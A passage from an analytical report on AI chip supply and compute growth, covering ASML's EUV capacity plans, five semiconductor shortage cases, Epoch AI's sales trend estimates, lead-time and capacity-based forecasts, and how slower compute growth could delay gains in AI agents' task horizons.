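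The plan described how many machines ASML would be able to build, but customers ordered fewer. In the third quarter of 2024, ASML received orders worth €2.6 billion, including €1.4 billion for EUV tools, and had sales of €7.5 billion (ASML, 2024). A year later, orders had doubled to €5.4 billion, including €3.6 billion for EUV tools, but sales were again €7.5 billion (ASML, 2025). A backlog kept deliveries steady while orders fluctuated, as it had for machine-tool makers in earlier decades.

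ASML has a mixed record of forecasting its own sales. In October 2024 it expected to sell €30 billion to €35 billion in 2025, and it sold about €32.7 billion, near the middle of the range. Its forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate. In mid-2025 Fouquet withdrew an earlier forecast of growth in 2026, citing trade disputes and global tensions, and the shares fell 11%. Three months later EUV orders reached their highest level in seven quarters, according to The Edge Singapore, but ASML still said only that sales in 2026 would not be lower than in 2025. By October 2026 it expected sales for the year to be 36% higher than in 2025.

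Both forecasts looked about a year ahead, so the difference comes from what customers did afterwards. ASML learns about AI demand through chipmakers, so its estimate in 2025 probably reflected accurately what they were telling it, but the chipmakers were too cautious.

Something similar happened with immersion DUV tools. During 2025, ASML expected much lower demand for them, and it entered 2026 with what Dassen called "a bit of a slow start", according to ASML (2026). Demand then recovered, and ASML had to speed up production again to deliver about 130 tools, the same number as in 2025.

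### The plans for 2027 and 2028

ASML raised its plans twice during 2026. The table gives the number of standard EUV tools, with Patel's March forecast for comparison.

| Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | ~70 | ~80 | Slightly over 100 by 2030 |
| ASML, April | At least 60 | At least 80 | |
| ASML, July | ~65 | ~85 | ~110 under study |
| ASML, October | ~65 | ~85 | More than 110 under study |

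In July ASML (2026) announced that it planned to add 30% to its 2026 capacity in 2027 and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028. Compounding the two increases gives

$$65 \times 1.3 \times 1.3 \approx 110.$$

If both increases were percentages of the 2026 level, the result would be 104. But an analyst on the July call used 110, and ASML's managers did not correct him, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* also gives 110. Either way, ASML would reach Patel's figure for 2030 about two years early.

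Patel was right that ASML depends on slow and specialized suppliers, but he underestimated how much they could do in a short time. ASML expected its output to rise by nearly half in 2026, from 44 tools to about 65. Fouquet said in July that the company could reach the 2028 number by making better use of its existing cleanrooms. Some of that space may date from its preparations to build 90 tools a year, in which case later increases will be harder. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026. The new campus is unlikely to contribute much before the end of 2028.

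The faster expansion changes the number of tools in use much less than it changes annual deliveries. Starting from 275 tools at the end of 2025, ASML's plan brings the total to about 535 at the end of 2028. Patel's path, with output rising steadily from 80 in 2027 to 100 in 2030, brings it to about 510. If ASML stayed at 110 a year after 2028, the total in 2030 would be about 755, or 7% above Patel's. If it kept raising output by 30% a year, the total would be about 860, or 23% above Patel's. An error in a forecast of tool deliveries therefore takes years to cause a large error in estimates of how many chips the world can make.

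The wafer capacity added by each year's deliveries is also growing faster than the number of tools. Dassen said in July that 30% more tools in 2027 would bring about 45% more wafer capacity than the tools delivered in 2026, because the mix of models is faster. If most of the 110 tools in 2028 are the model that processes 260 wafers an hour, that year's deliveries would add about twice as much capacity as those of 2026. Chipmakers would still have to install the tools, so most of the extra chips would come in 2029.

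On this plan, the number of tools in use grows by about 25% a year. New AI compute has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so the amount per tool would have to double every year to stay on that trend. This can come from shifting tools from other products to AI, running tools faster and using better chip designs. AI's share of tools has a fixed limit, as does its share of 3 nm wafers.

In July, Dassen described 85 tools in 2027 as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of its suppliers. By October, Fouquet was saying that planned supply "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" in 2027 or 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Customers were already placing orders for 2028, and some had asked about 2029 and 2030. ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 tools in 2028 but gave no new number.

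This supports Patel's view that EUV tools will limit chip output later in the decade, though it doesn't show how large the shortage will be. A chipmaker cannot place duplicate orders with another EUV supplier. But ASML's order total, like the forecasts TSMC receives, may count the same demand more than once if TSMC, Samsung and Intel all order tools for one chip designer's business. ASML also gains from a reputation for scarcity, since it has just negotiated higher prices with its main customers, and Dassen expects most of the effect in 2028 and later. Still, these orders are firmer than the requests that misled the industry in 2022, because chipmakers make down payments on tools and have long-term agreements with their own buyers.

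Because chipmakers buy most of their tools to expand, ASML could go from too little capacity to too much within a year or two. At the end of 2028, increasing the number of tools in use by 10% would take only about 54 new ones. Replacements would add few, since some of the earliest production tools are still in use. ASML is preparing the staff, mirrors and floor space to build 110 tools a year, so about half of that capacity would be unused even with chip output still growing by 10%.

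## What the five cases share and whether total AI compute left its trend

In all five cases, suppliers had to choose their capacity before they knew how much customers would want. The cases differ in how long suppliers took to catch up and in what buyers could use in the meantime. The fab building times in the table come from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

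| Case | Main suppliers | Time to expand | Ordering and investment | Substitutes | Length of shortage | Effect on AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2020–2023 | Many | 2–4 years or more for a fab | Double ordering, then a surplus | Very few for carmakers | About 2 years; longer for cars | None visible in training runs |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 1 year in existing buildings | Some buyers resold H100s; TSMC added less than customers asked for | Older chip generations | About 2 years; scarce again in 2026 | Fewer H100s than buyers wanted |
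| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | 2–4 years or more for a fab | TSMC kept spending flat in 2023 and 2024 | Wafers meant for phones; older processes | Since late 2025 | Fewer TPUs than Google wanted |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years | Producers cut investment in 2023; some reports of hoarding | Memory meant for phones and PCs; less memory per server | Since 2025; little relief before late 2027 | Probably fewer AI chips, some with slower memory |
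| EUV tools | ASML | About 2 years to go from 65 to 110 tools a year | In 2025 ASML delivered half of what it had planned to be able to build | Upgrades to older tools | Expected in 2027 and 2028 | Little so far |

### Why packaging recovered faster

The number of suppliers is a poor predictor of how fast they can expand. TSMC dominates both advanced packaging and leading-edge wafers. It expanded packaging almost fivefold in two years but can't do the same with wafers. Three competing memory makers have also expanded more slowly than TSMC did in packaging. The main difference is that logic and memory fabs need new cleanrooms, which CNAS considers a main reason neither industry can respond quickly to a surge in demand.

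A shortage that ends within two years mostly delays growth in compute, and suppliers may have made up the lost output by 2030. A shortage that lasts four years or more can lower the growth rate for most of the forecast period.

Relieving one bottleneck also exposes the next, sometimes with little warning. According to CNAS, TSMC was using about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025. By late 2025 the lines were running near or above 100%, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. A forecaster who looked at wafers in early 2025 would have seen spare capacity in what became a bottleneck within a year. Packaging can still limit individual companies. CNAS cites reports that a lack of CoWoS capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million chips to three million.

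A shortage at one link in the supply chain can help cause a shortage at another. CNAS describes power for data centers as the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025. When a company expects to run short of power, it orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

The 2020 to 2023 shortage is the only case with clear evidence of widespread over-ordering, and the only one that has ended in a surplus. Over-ordering is easiest to see when customers cancel orders, so it may yet turn out to have been common in the later cases too. So far, those cases offer more evidence of cautious suppliers than of over-ordering.

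The five cases are also connected, which makes them closer to one long cycle than to five independent tests of how chip supply behaves. CNAS argues that chipmakers are reluctant to expand because they remember the losses that followed the pandemic boom. That caution kept investment low in 2023 and 2024 and left them short of capacity in 2026. Earlier busts had cut the number of significant memory-chip producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones, and the survivors saw what overbuilding did to the others.

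### The measured growth rate

Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, a doubling time of seven months. The 90% interval, which comes from the standard error of the fitted slope, is 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling time of six to eight months.

The data cover Nvidia from early 2022 and Google from late 2022, but Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI expects the missing earlier data to have little effect on the growth rate because those three companies made up less than 10% of the total in early 2024, but that seems to be their share of all chips sold up to then. They made up 25% of sales in the first quarter of 2024 alone, so adding them raised that quarter's figure by a third.

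A line fitted to the 12 quarters from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 gives growth of 4.0-fold a year for all five companies and 3.6-fold for Nvidia and Google alone, both above the published 3.3. Epoch AI had only partial sales data for the last quarter in its table. Including that quarter lowers the rate for all five to about 3.2, so incomplete data may explain the difference.

These rates all fall within the published interval, but Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of 2.5-fold growth since 2024 falls below it. Epoch AI also found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024. The slowdown was not statistically significant and may have been a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

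Longer records suggest that 2.5-fold annual growth is normal and 2023 was the exception. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips in each and the performance per chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips had doubled every ten months since 2020, equivalent to 2.3-fold growth a year. The comparisons are imperfect because the supercomputer data cover only 10 to 20% of capacity and neither source measures quarterly sales.

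If 2.5-fold annual growth is normal, roughly sixfold growth in 2023 left quarterly sales 2.4 times as high as the old trend implied, or almost a year ahead of it. The largest known departure of AI compute from its trend was therefore upward, and a surge in demand caused it.

Better chips made much of that surge possible. According to Epoch AI's table, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because the H100 had replaced the A100.

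### Deviations from the line

Nvidia and Google are the only companies with data for all 12 quarters. The table compares their combined sales with the line that best fits those sales.

| Quarter | Sales, in millions of H100-equivalents | Difference from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | −22% |
| Q1 2023 | 0.12 | −27% |
| Q2 2023 | 0.24 | +11% |
| Q3 2023 | 0.39 | +30% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | +28% |
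| Q1 2024 | 0.69 | +21% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.82 | +5% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.02 | −6% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.52 | +3% |
| Q1 2025 | 2.14 | +5% |
| Q2 2025 | 2.52 | −10% |
| Q3 2025 | 3.17 | −17% |

Sales start below the line, rise above it for more than a year and end below it again. Fitting a straight line to growth that is fast at first and then slows produces this pattern. Random ups and downs would rarely do so.

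Deviations from the trend in consecutive quarters have a correlation of about 0.5. A common correction for this makes the standard error about 1.8 times as large, which would widen Epoch AI's interval from 2.7–4.1 to roughly 2.3–4.8. Twelve quarters are too few to measure the correlation well, but the wider interval would have included the later rate of 2.5.

The shortages are hard to find in these figures. Buyers waited longest for H100s in late 2023, when sales were nearly 30% above the trend line. That line is fitted to sales alone and doesn't measure demand, so supply can be far above trend and still fall short of what buyers want.

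Blackwell's delay isn't visible in the sales data either. Sales in the last quarter of 2024 were 3% above the trend line. If the delay reduced sales by the upper estimate of 350,000 H100-equivalents in the three months to January 2025, sales without it could have been nearly 20% above trend.

The data also smooth out some of the real variation. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI assumes that sales are constant within each fiscal quarter. Its figure for a calendar quarter therefore combines one-third of one fiscal quarter's sales with two-thirds of the next's. If sales varied independently from one fiscal quarter to the next, this would reduce the typical size of the swings by about 25%. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for its sales estimates also span a factor of about two, so deviations of a few percent mean little.

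Supply from individual companies is much less steady than the total. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A year earlier, Google's TPUs were at about 0.8 million. TPU supply therefore grew only about 25% over the next nine months and then doubled in three, although growth over the full year matched the world trend of 2.5-fold.

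### Why revenue is a poor substitute

Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth was close to that rate in 2025 but faster before and after. In the table, revenue is for the quarter ending in October, and compute growth is year over year for the third calendar quarter.

| Year | Nvidia's data-center revenue, in billions of dollars | Growth in revenue | Growth in compute sold by Nvidia |
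|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14.5 | | |
| 2024 | 30.8 | 2.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 51.2 | 1.7-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2026 | 107.6 | 2.1-fold | |

The 2025 revenue comes from Nvidia. The 2026 rebound lasted more than one quarter, since Nvidia (2026) had already reported 117% growth for the quarter that ended in July.

Nvidia's revenue growth slowed from 2024 to 2025, but growth in the compute it sold sped up because a dollar began to buy more computing. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell came to make up most new spending. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, according to Epoch AI.

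A forecaster who extrapolated from revenue would have expected compute growth to slow in 2025. Total compute can grow steadily when two unsteady trends happen to offset each other, but the next chip generation may not arrive just as spending slows.

### Converting delays into shortfalls

If compute grows by a factor of $G$ each year and every delivery arrives $d$ years late, the stock falls short of its trend by

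$$1 - G^{-d}.$$

| Delay | Shortfall at 2.5-fold growth | Shortfall at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 9% |
| 3 months | 20% | 26% |
| 6 months | 37% | 45% |
| 1 year | 60% | 70% |

When the stock of AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a one-quarter delay leaves it 26% below trend, and a one-year delay leaves it 70% below. Companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A one-quarter delay would have reduced that total to about 15 million, and a one-year delay would have reduced it to about 6 million.

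These shortfalls last as long as the delay does. Losing a single quarter of sales has the same effect at first, because at 3.3-fold annual growth the latest quarter makes up 26% of all sales so far. But if deliveries return to their original schedule, the gap shrinks to 8% within a year because the total stock has grown so much.

The formula can also convert a shortfall into a delay. The three-month delay to Blackwell, the most important new chip of the year, left the stock of AI compute at the end of 2024 at most about 5% smaller. At 3.3-fold growth a year, that is equivalent to delaying all AI compute by at most about 16 days.

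Uncertainty about the growth rate matters more over longer periods. Over four years, Epoch AI's interval covers

$$2.7^4 \approx 53 \quad\text{to}\quad 4.1^4 \approx 283,$$

so the high end is more than five times the low end. At the central rate, the gap between them takes 1.4 years to cover. A forecaster who trusts the interval completely is thus already more uncertain about compute four years ahead than a one-year delay would justify. None of this allows for a new shock, such as a war over Taiwan or a collapse in AI spending. Growth at 2.5-fold would give only a 39-fold increase, which is less than the low end even without a shock.

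### The case for smooth growth

Epoch AI estimates that total sales rose in every quarter from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, despite shortages, export rules and the Blackwell delay. There are good reasons to expect such resilience.

The stock of compute varies less than quarterly sales. Nvidia's and Google's sales typically differed from the fitted line by about 20%. At 3.3-fold growth, such deviations would move the stock by only about 8% if they were independent, and about 11% if they had the correlation of 0.5 found above.

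Growth at other suppliers can also offset one supplier's problems. AMD's AI chip sales, measured in H100-equivalents, halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. You et al. attribute AMD's troubles to US export controls and weak demand for a new chip. Total sales by all five companies rose 60% over the same period.

Buyers and designers also adapt. Nvidia sold more Hopper chips while Blackwell was late. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, it moved the TSMC capacity to Rubin chips for American customers, according to CNAS. AI companies have taken wafer and memory supply from phone and PC makers.

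Old chips become more valuable in a shortage, so their owners have a reason to keep them running. The price of renting an H100 rose about 30% in the months after November 2025 because customers could not get newer models, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. CNAS reports that Meta plans to run some older data centers for longer because it cannot buy servers fast enough.

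Finally, high prices and unfilled orders encourage suppliers to expand. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and ASML now expects to reach in 2028 the output that Patel had forecast for 2030. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips kept growing about fourfold a year even while HBM was scarce.

Together, these arguments give a forecaster good reason to ignore most single-product delays and bad quarters, but much weaker reason to ignore a long shortage or a bust.

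### What a short boom cannot reveal

Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022, and demand for AI chips has boomed for nearly all of that time. A new fab can take longer than that to plan, build and bring to full output. The data therefore can't show how AI compute behaves over a full cycle of shortage, investment and surplus.

Four years without a collapse in AI chip sales can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a yearly risk of about one in two. This assumes that a collapse has the same chance $p$ of happening each year, independently of other years, so the chance of seeing none in four years is $(1-p)^4$. That chance is still about 5% when $p$ is 53%. The real risk is probably far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from contracts, customers' finances and the history of other chip markets.

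Some of the buffers that kept growth smooth are also running out. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies had almost no headroom left in CoWoS packaging or HBM in 2025. There is more room to shift wafers from phones to AI chips, but that capacity can only be shifted once. Selling an older generation of chips doesn't avoid a shortage of packaging or memory, because those chips need both too.

The effect of high prices on supply is a weaker reason for confidence than it first appears. High prices can increase packaging supply within about a year, but they take several years to increase fab capacity, and the expansion can then end in a surplus, as it did in memory in 2022.

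The timing of investment adds to the problem because Epoch AI fitted its 3.3-fold rate to sales from before 2026, and much of the effect of low investment in 2023 and 2024 had yet to appear in those sales.

Even a severe bust would probably slow the growth of the stock of AI compute rather than shrink it. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year and quarterly sales then stay flat for a year, it still grows by 82% but ends the year 27% below trend, equivalent to a delay of about four months. If quarterly sales instead halve and stay there for the year, the stock grows by 41% and ends 44% below trend, equivalent to a delay of seven or eight months. The speed of recovery would depend on whether suppliers kept building during the slump. Memory makers cut back after the last one.

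## Forecasts that account for lead times and limited capacity

The record of AI chip sales is too short to show what happens to compute in a bust, so some forecasters start from physical limits instead. They add up planned factory capacity, or estimate how long each expansion takes or how much of the world's compute a developer could still take over. Epoch AI has published a forecast of each kind since 2024, and parts of them can already be compared with what happened.

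### Adding up factory capacity

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030, with an 80% interval for each estimate.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread across US sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
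| Chip production | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

A training run has to satisfy all four constraints at once. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2×10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, which is about the size that fourfold annual growth alone would predict.

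Epoch AI based its chip estimate on how fast suppliers could expand packaging capacity and production of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's packaging capacity had recently grown by 30 to 100% a year, and the company planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for its high-bandwidth memory to grow 60% a year, while one research firm expected the industry's volume to grow 45%. Epoch AI therefore assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year.

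That range widens quickly over five years. If the industry starts at 2 million chips a year and grows at the low rate, or starts at 4.5 million and grows at the high rate, annual production in 2030 is

$$2 \times 1.3^5 \approx 7.4 \text{ million} \quad\text{or}\quad 4.5 \times 2^5 = 144 \text{ million}.$$

The starting points differ by a factor of 2.3 and the growth over five years differs by a factor of 8.6, so most of the gap comes from the growth rate.

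Epoch AI then assumed that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's, and that one developer could use about 26% of the world's stock for a single run. These assumptions give a median of 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. At 2×10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilization, 100 million would complete 9×10²⁹ operations in a little over four months. A run of 2×10²⁹ operations would need only about 16 million for six months.

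Epoch AI did not expect processor wafers to limit production. Nvidia's H100s were on course to use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity in 2024. Epoch assumed that leading-edge wafer output would grow 5 to 20% a year and that about a fifth of the wafers would go to data-center AI chips. It thought AI chips could plausibly take over TSMC's best processes, as Apple had done with 3 nm in 2023, but left this out of its main forecast.

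### How the capacity forecast has held up

The packaging assumption has been fairly accurate. Alderson, in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, cites Morgan Stanley estimates that customers' use of CoWoS wafers would rise from 117,000 in 2023 to 370,000 in 2024, 670,000 in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. By these estimates, use grew 3.2-fold in 2024, well above Epoch AI's range, and then grows by an average of 1.6-fold a year through 2026, the rate TSMC had planned.

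Epoch AI had expected wafers to be plentiful, but by SemiAnalysis's estimates they are now a bottleneck, with AI taking just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. The mistake did not make the forecast of total compute too high, because AI companies got many of those wafers by outbidding phone makers.

The chip forecast now looks too low, if anything. If 100 million H100-equivalents are 26% of the stock, the total is about 385 million. Companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow only 1.8-fold a year to reach that total by the end of 2030. At the 2.5-fold annual rate Epoch AI measured for recent chip sales, the stock would pass it in early 2029.

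Power may also have been less of a constraint than Epoch AI expected. Its central estimate had the best-supplied developer gathering about 8 gigawatts for one training run by 2030. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI already expects its data centers to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. But this is a plan, and OpenAI would use much of that power to serve customers.

The largest known run is close to the forecast path. Fourfold growth from the largest runs of mid-2024 gives about 6×10²⁶ operations by mid-2026, when the largest known run used roughly 5×10²⁶. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the largest run may have used more.

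The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, still cites the 2024 study to support its view that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest runs from growing at current rates until 2030, provided investment continues. It also states that chip production could support runs 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's median estimate was about 45,000 times, with a range from 5,000 to 250,000.

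Epoch AI tested fourfold annual growth, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the current rate at about fivefold and calculates that this would make training runs about 3,000 times larger by 2030. An increase of that size from 5×10²⁶ operations would give 1.5×10³⁰, more than seven times what Epoch AI found feasible. Chip output has grown fast enough to make such a run more plausible than it looked in 2024, but Epoch AI's study doesn't support it.

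### Does every tenfold increase add a year?

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow even if suppliers could physically support it. Investors don't know whether a cluster ten times as large will pay for itself, so they prefer to build in steps and check the returns before going further. Larger steps take longer to build, so investors wait longer for the results.

| What a developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
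|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a fab upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

With investment on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the midpoints of these ranges rises by about one year for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI applied that rate to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive after

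$$\frac{\ln(1000/15)}{\ln 2.2} \approx 5.3 \text{ years},$$

or in late 2030. Epoch AI's projection with lead times moves the date to about 2035.

The stated rule does not produce a delay that long. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. At one year per step, the delay is 1.8 years. Epoch AI explains that the delays accumulate, which could mean that the first tenfold step adds one year and the second adds two, but the total would still be only 2.6 years.

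| Delay for each tenfold increase | Date of a trillion-dollar cluster | Growth per year on the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 | 2.2-fold |
| 4 months | Mid-2031 | 2.0-fold |
| 8 months | Early 2032 | 1.9-fold |
| 1 year | Second half of 2032 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year, then 2 years | Mid-2033 | 1.7-fold |
| 2.5 years | 2035 | 1.5-fold |

The forecast reaches 2035 only if each tenfold step adds about 2.5 years of lead time. Lead times rise that steeply between upgrading a fab and building a new one, but not over the rest of the range. TSMC also builds fabs for many customers at once, so it may have started building a fab years before a developer needs its output in 2030.

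Epoch AI gave several reasons why the effect could be smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors may find ways to judge returns before a model is on sale. Epoch AI also wrote that lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, which is hard to reconcile with its main estimate of about a year. It expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two because developers could give them a larger share of their compute.

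The argument depends most on whether investors wait. A long lead time doesn't slow growth by itself. If a company orders a larger cluster every year, three years ahead, it still receives a larger cluster every year. Growth slows only if the company waits to see what the last cluster earns before ordering the next.

Spending in 2026 suggests that companies are not waiting. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025, compared with the table's rates of 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected combined capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion that year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that nine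 large cloud companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and increase their spending by another 60% in 2027. TrendForce had previously expected 50% growth in 2027.

Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months.

Some of the extra money pays for higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that equipment costs are adding to budgets, so as memory and other parts become more expensive, compute grows less than the dollar figures suggest. One strong year is also a weak test of forecasts that account for lead times, because lead times should matter most when clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Financial analysts expect spending growth to slow sharply. Vanguard's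 *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the big cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030.

Lead times are a good guide to how soon a supplier can respond to new demand. So far, there is little evidence for a five-year delay in OpenAI's growth.

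### How long a developer can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's supply of compute as long as others have compute to give up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the two companies used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

The estimate is rougher than most of Epoch AI's data. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million. Together, the two developers had about 17% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation if installation takes one quarter, or over 22% of 12 million if it takes two. Cloud companies also run the two developers' models for their own customers, which could raise the combined share by up to about five percentage points.

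If a developer's compute grows by a factor of $G_d$ each year and the world's grows by $G_w$, the developer's share after $t$ years is

$$s(t) = s_0 \left(\frac{G_d}{G_w}\right)^t.$$

Epoch AI's example starts with the two developers together holding 20% of the world's compute. If their combined compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year.

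| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

They would hold all of the world's AI compute seven months after the end of year five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. In practice their growth would slow earlier, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of that share for their own models, search results and advertising, and because export rules keep some chips in China out of American developers' reach.

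The date depends heavily on how fast the world's compute grows. The table shows how long the two companies would take to reach 50% or 80% of that compute if they start at 20% and their own compute grows fourfold a year.

| Growth of world compute | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.9 | 2.9 |

If the stock of compute starts growing at the 2.5-fold rate of recent chip sales, the two companies could reach half of it around the end of 2027. A chip shortage therefore slows the leading developers later but more suddenly than it slows the world as a whole. It reduces the compute that everyone shares and also makes the leaders' headroom run out sooner.

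Developers can use up headroom by renting existing chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without requiring new chips. Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of that year's rise in chip rental prices.

Once the headroom is gone, developers could sustain fourfold annual growth only if the whole industry grew that fast. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so world spending on AI compute would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute would keep growing, but more slowly.

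### What slower compute growth would do to AI capability

The model of Whitfill and colleagues, which ties the time horizon of AI agents to research compute, shows how much such a slowdown could matter. With $Y$ for the time horizon, $C$ for training compute, $A$ for the efficiency of algorithms and $E$ for the compute used in experiments, the full model is

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

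The parameter $\beta$ captures how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ how much more progress comes from running more experiments. When $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. If $F$ is a power law with exponent $\gamma$, then

$$\frac{d \ln Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d \ln C}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d \ln E}{dt}\right).$$

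They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If the shares of compute used for training and experiments stay fixed, a slowdown in compute growth slows the horizon's growth proportionally.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research compute grew at about the same rate. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the model implies that the horizon would double about every nine months. At 1.8-fold growth, it would double every 14 months.

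Under OpenAI's spending projections, the milestone of agents completing one-month tasks is delayed by four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. The delays are uneven because agents reach some milestones before compute growth slows in about 2028, but every later doubling takes longer.

The delays depend heavily on how well the power law holds. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening they saw among the largest models, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model has a much smaller effect. If compute growth halves while the number of researchers keeps growing as before, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

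Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful. The first is that developers will keep dividing compute in the same proportions. Epoch AI expects them to give training runs a larger share when compute is scarce, which would help the next AI model but leave less compute for experiments that improve later ones. The second is that AI systems won't speed up research enough to overcome a compute shortage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers already routinely use AI to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. If that work makes experiments much more productive, the delays will be shorter.

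Nobody can check these delays yet, because the scenario's slowdown has not begun. OpenAI's tripling of compute spending in 2026 makes a slowdown before 2028 less likely, but it also brings forward the date when the company runs out of room for further growth.

### Practices that would improve compute forecasts

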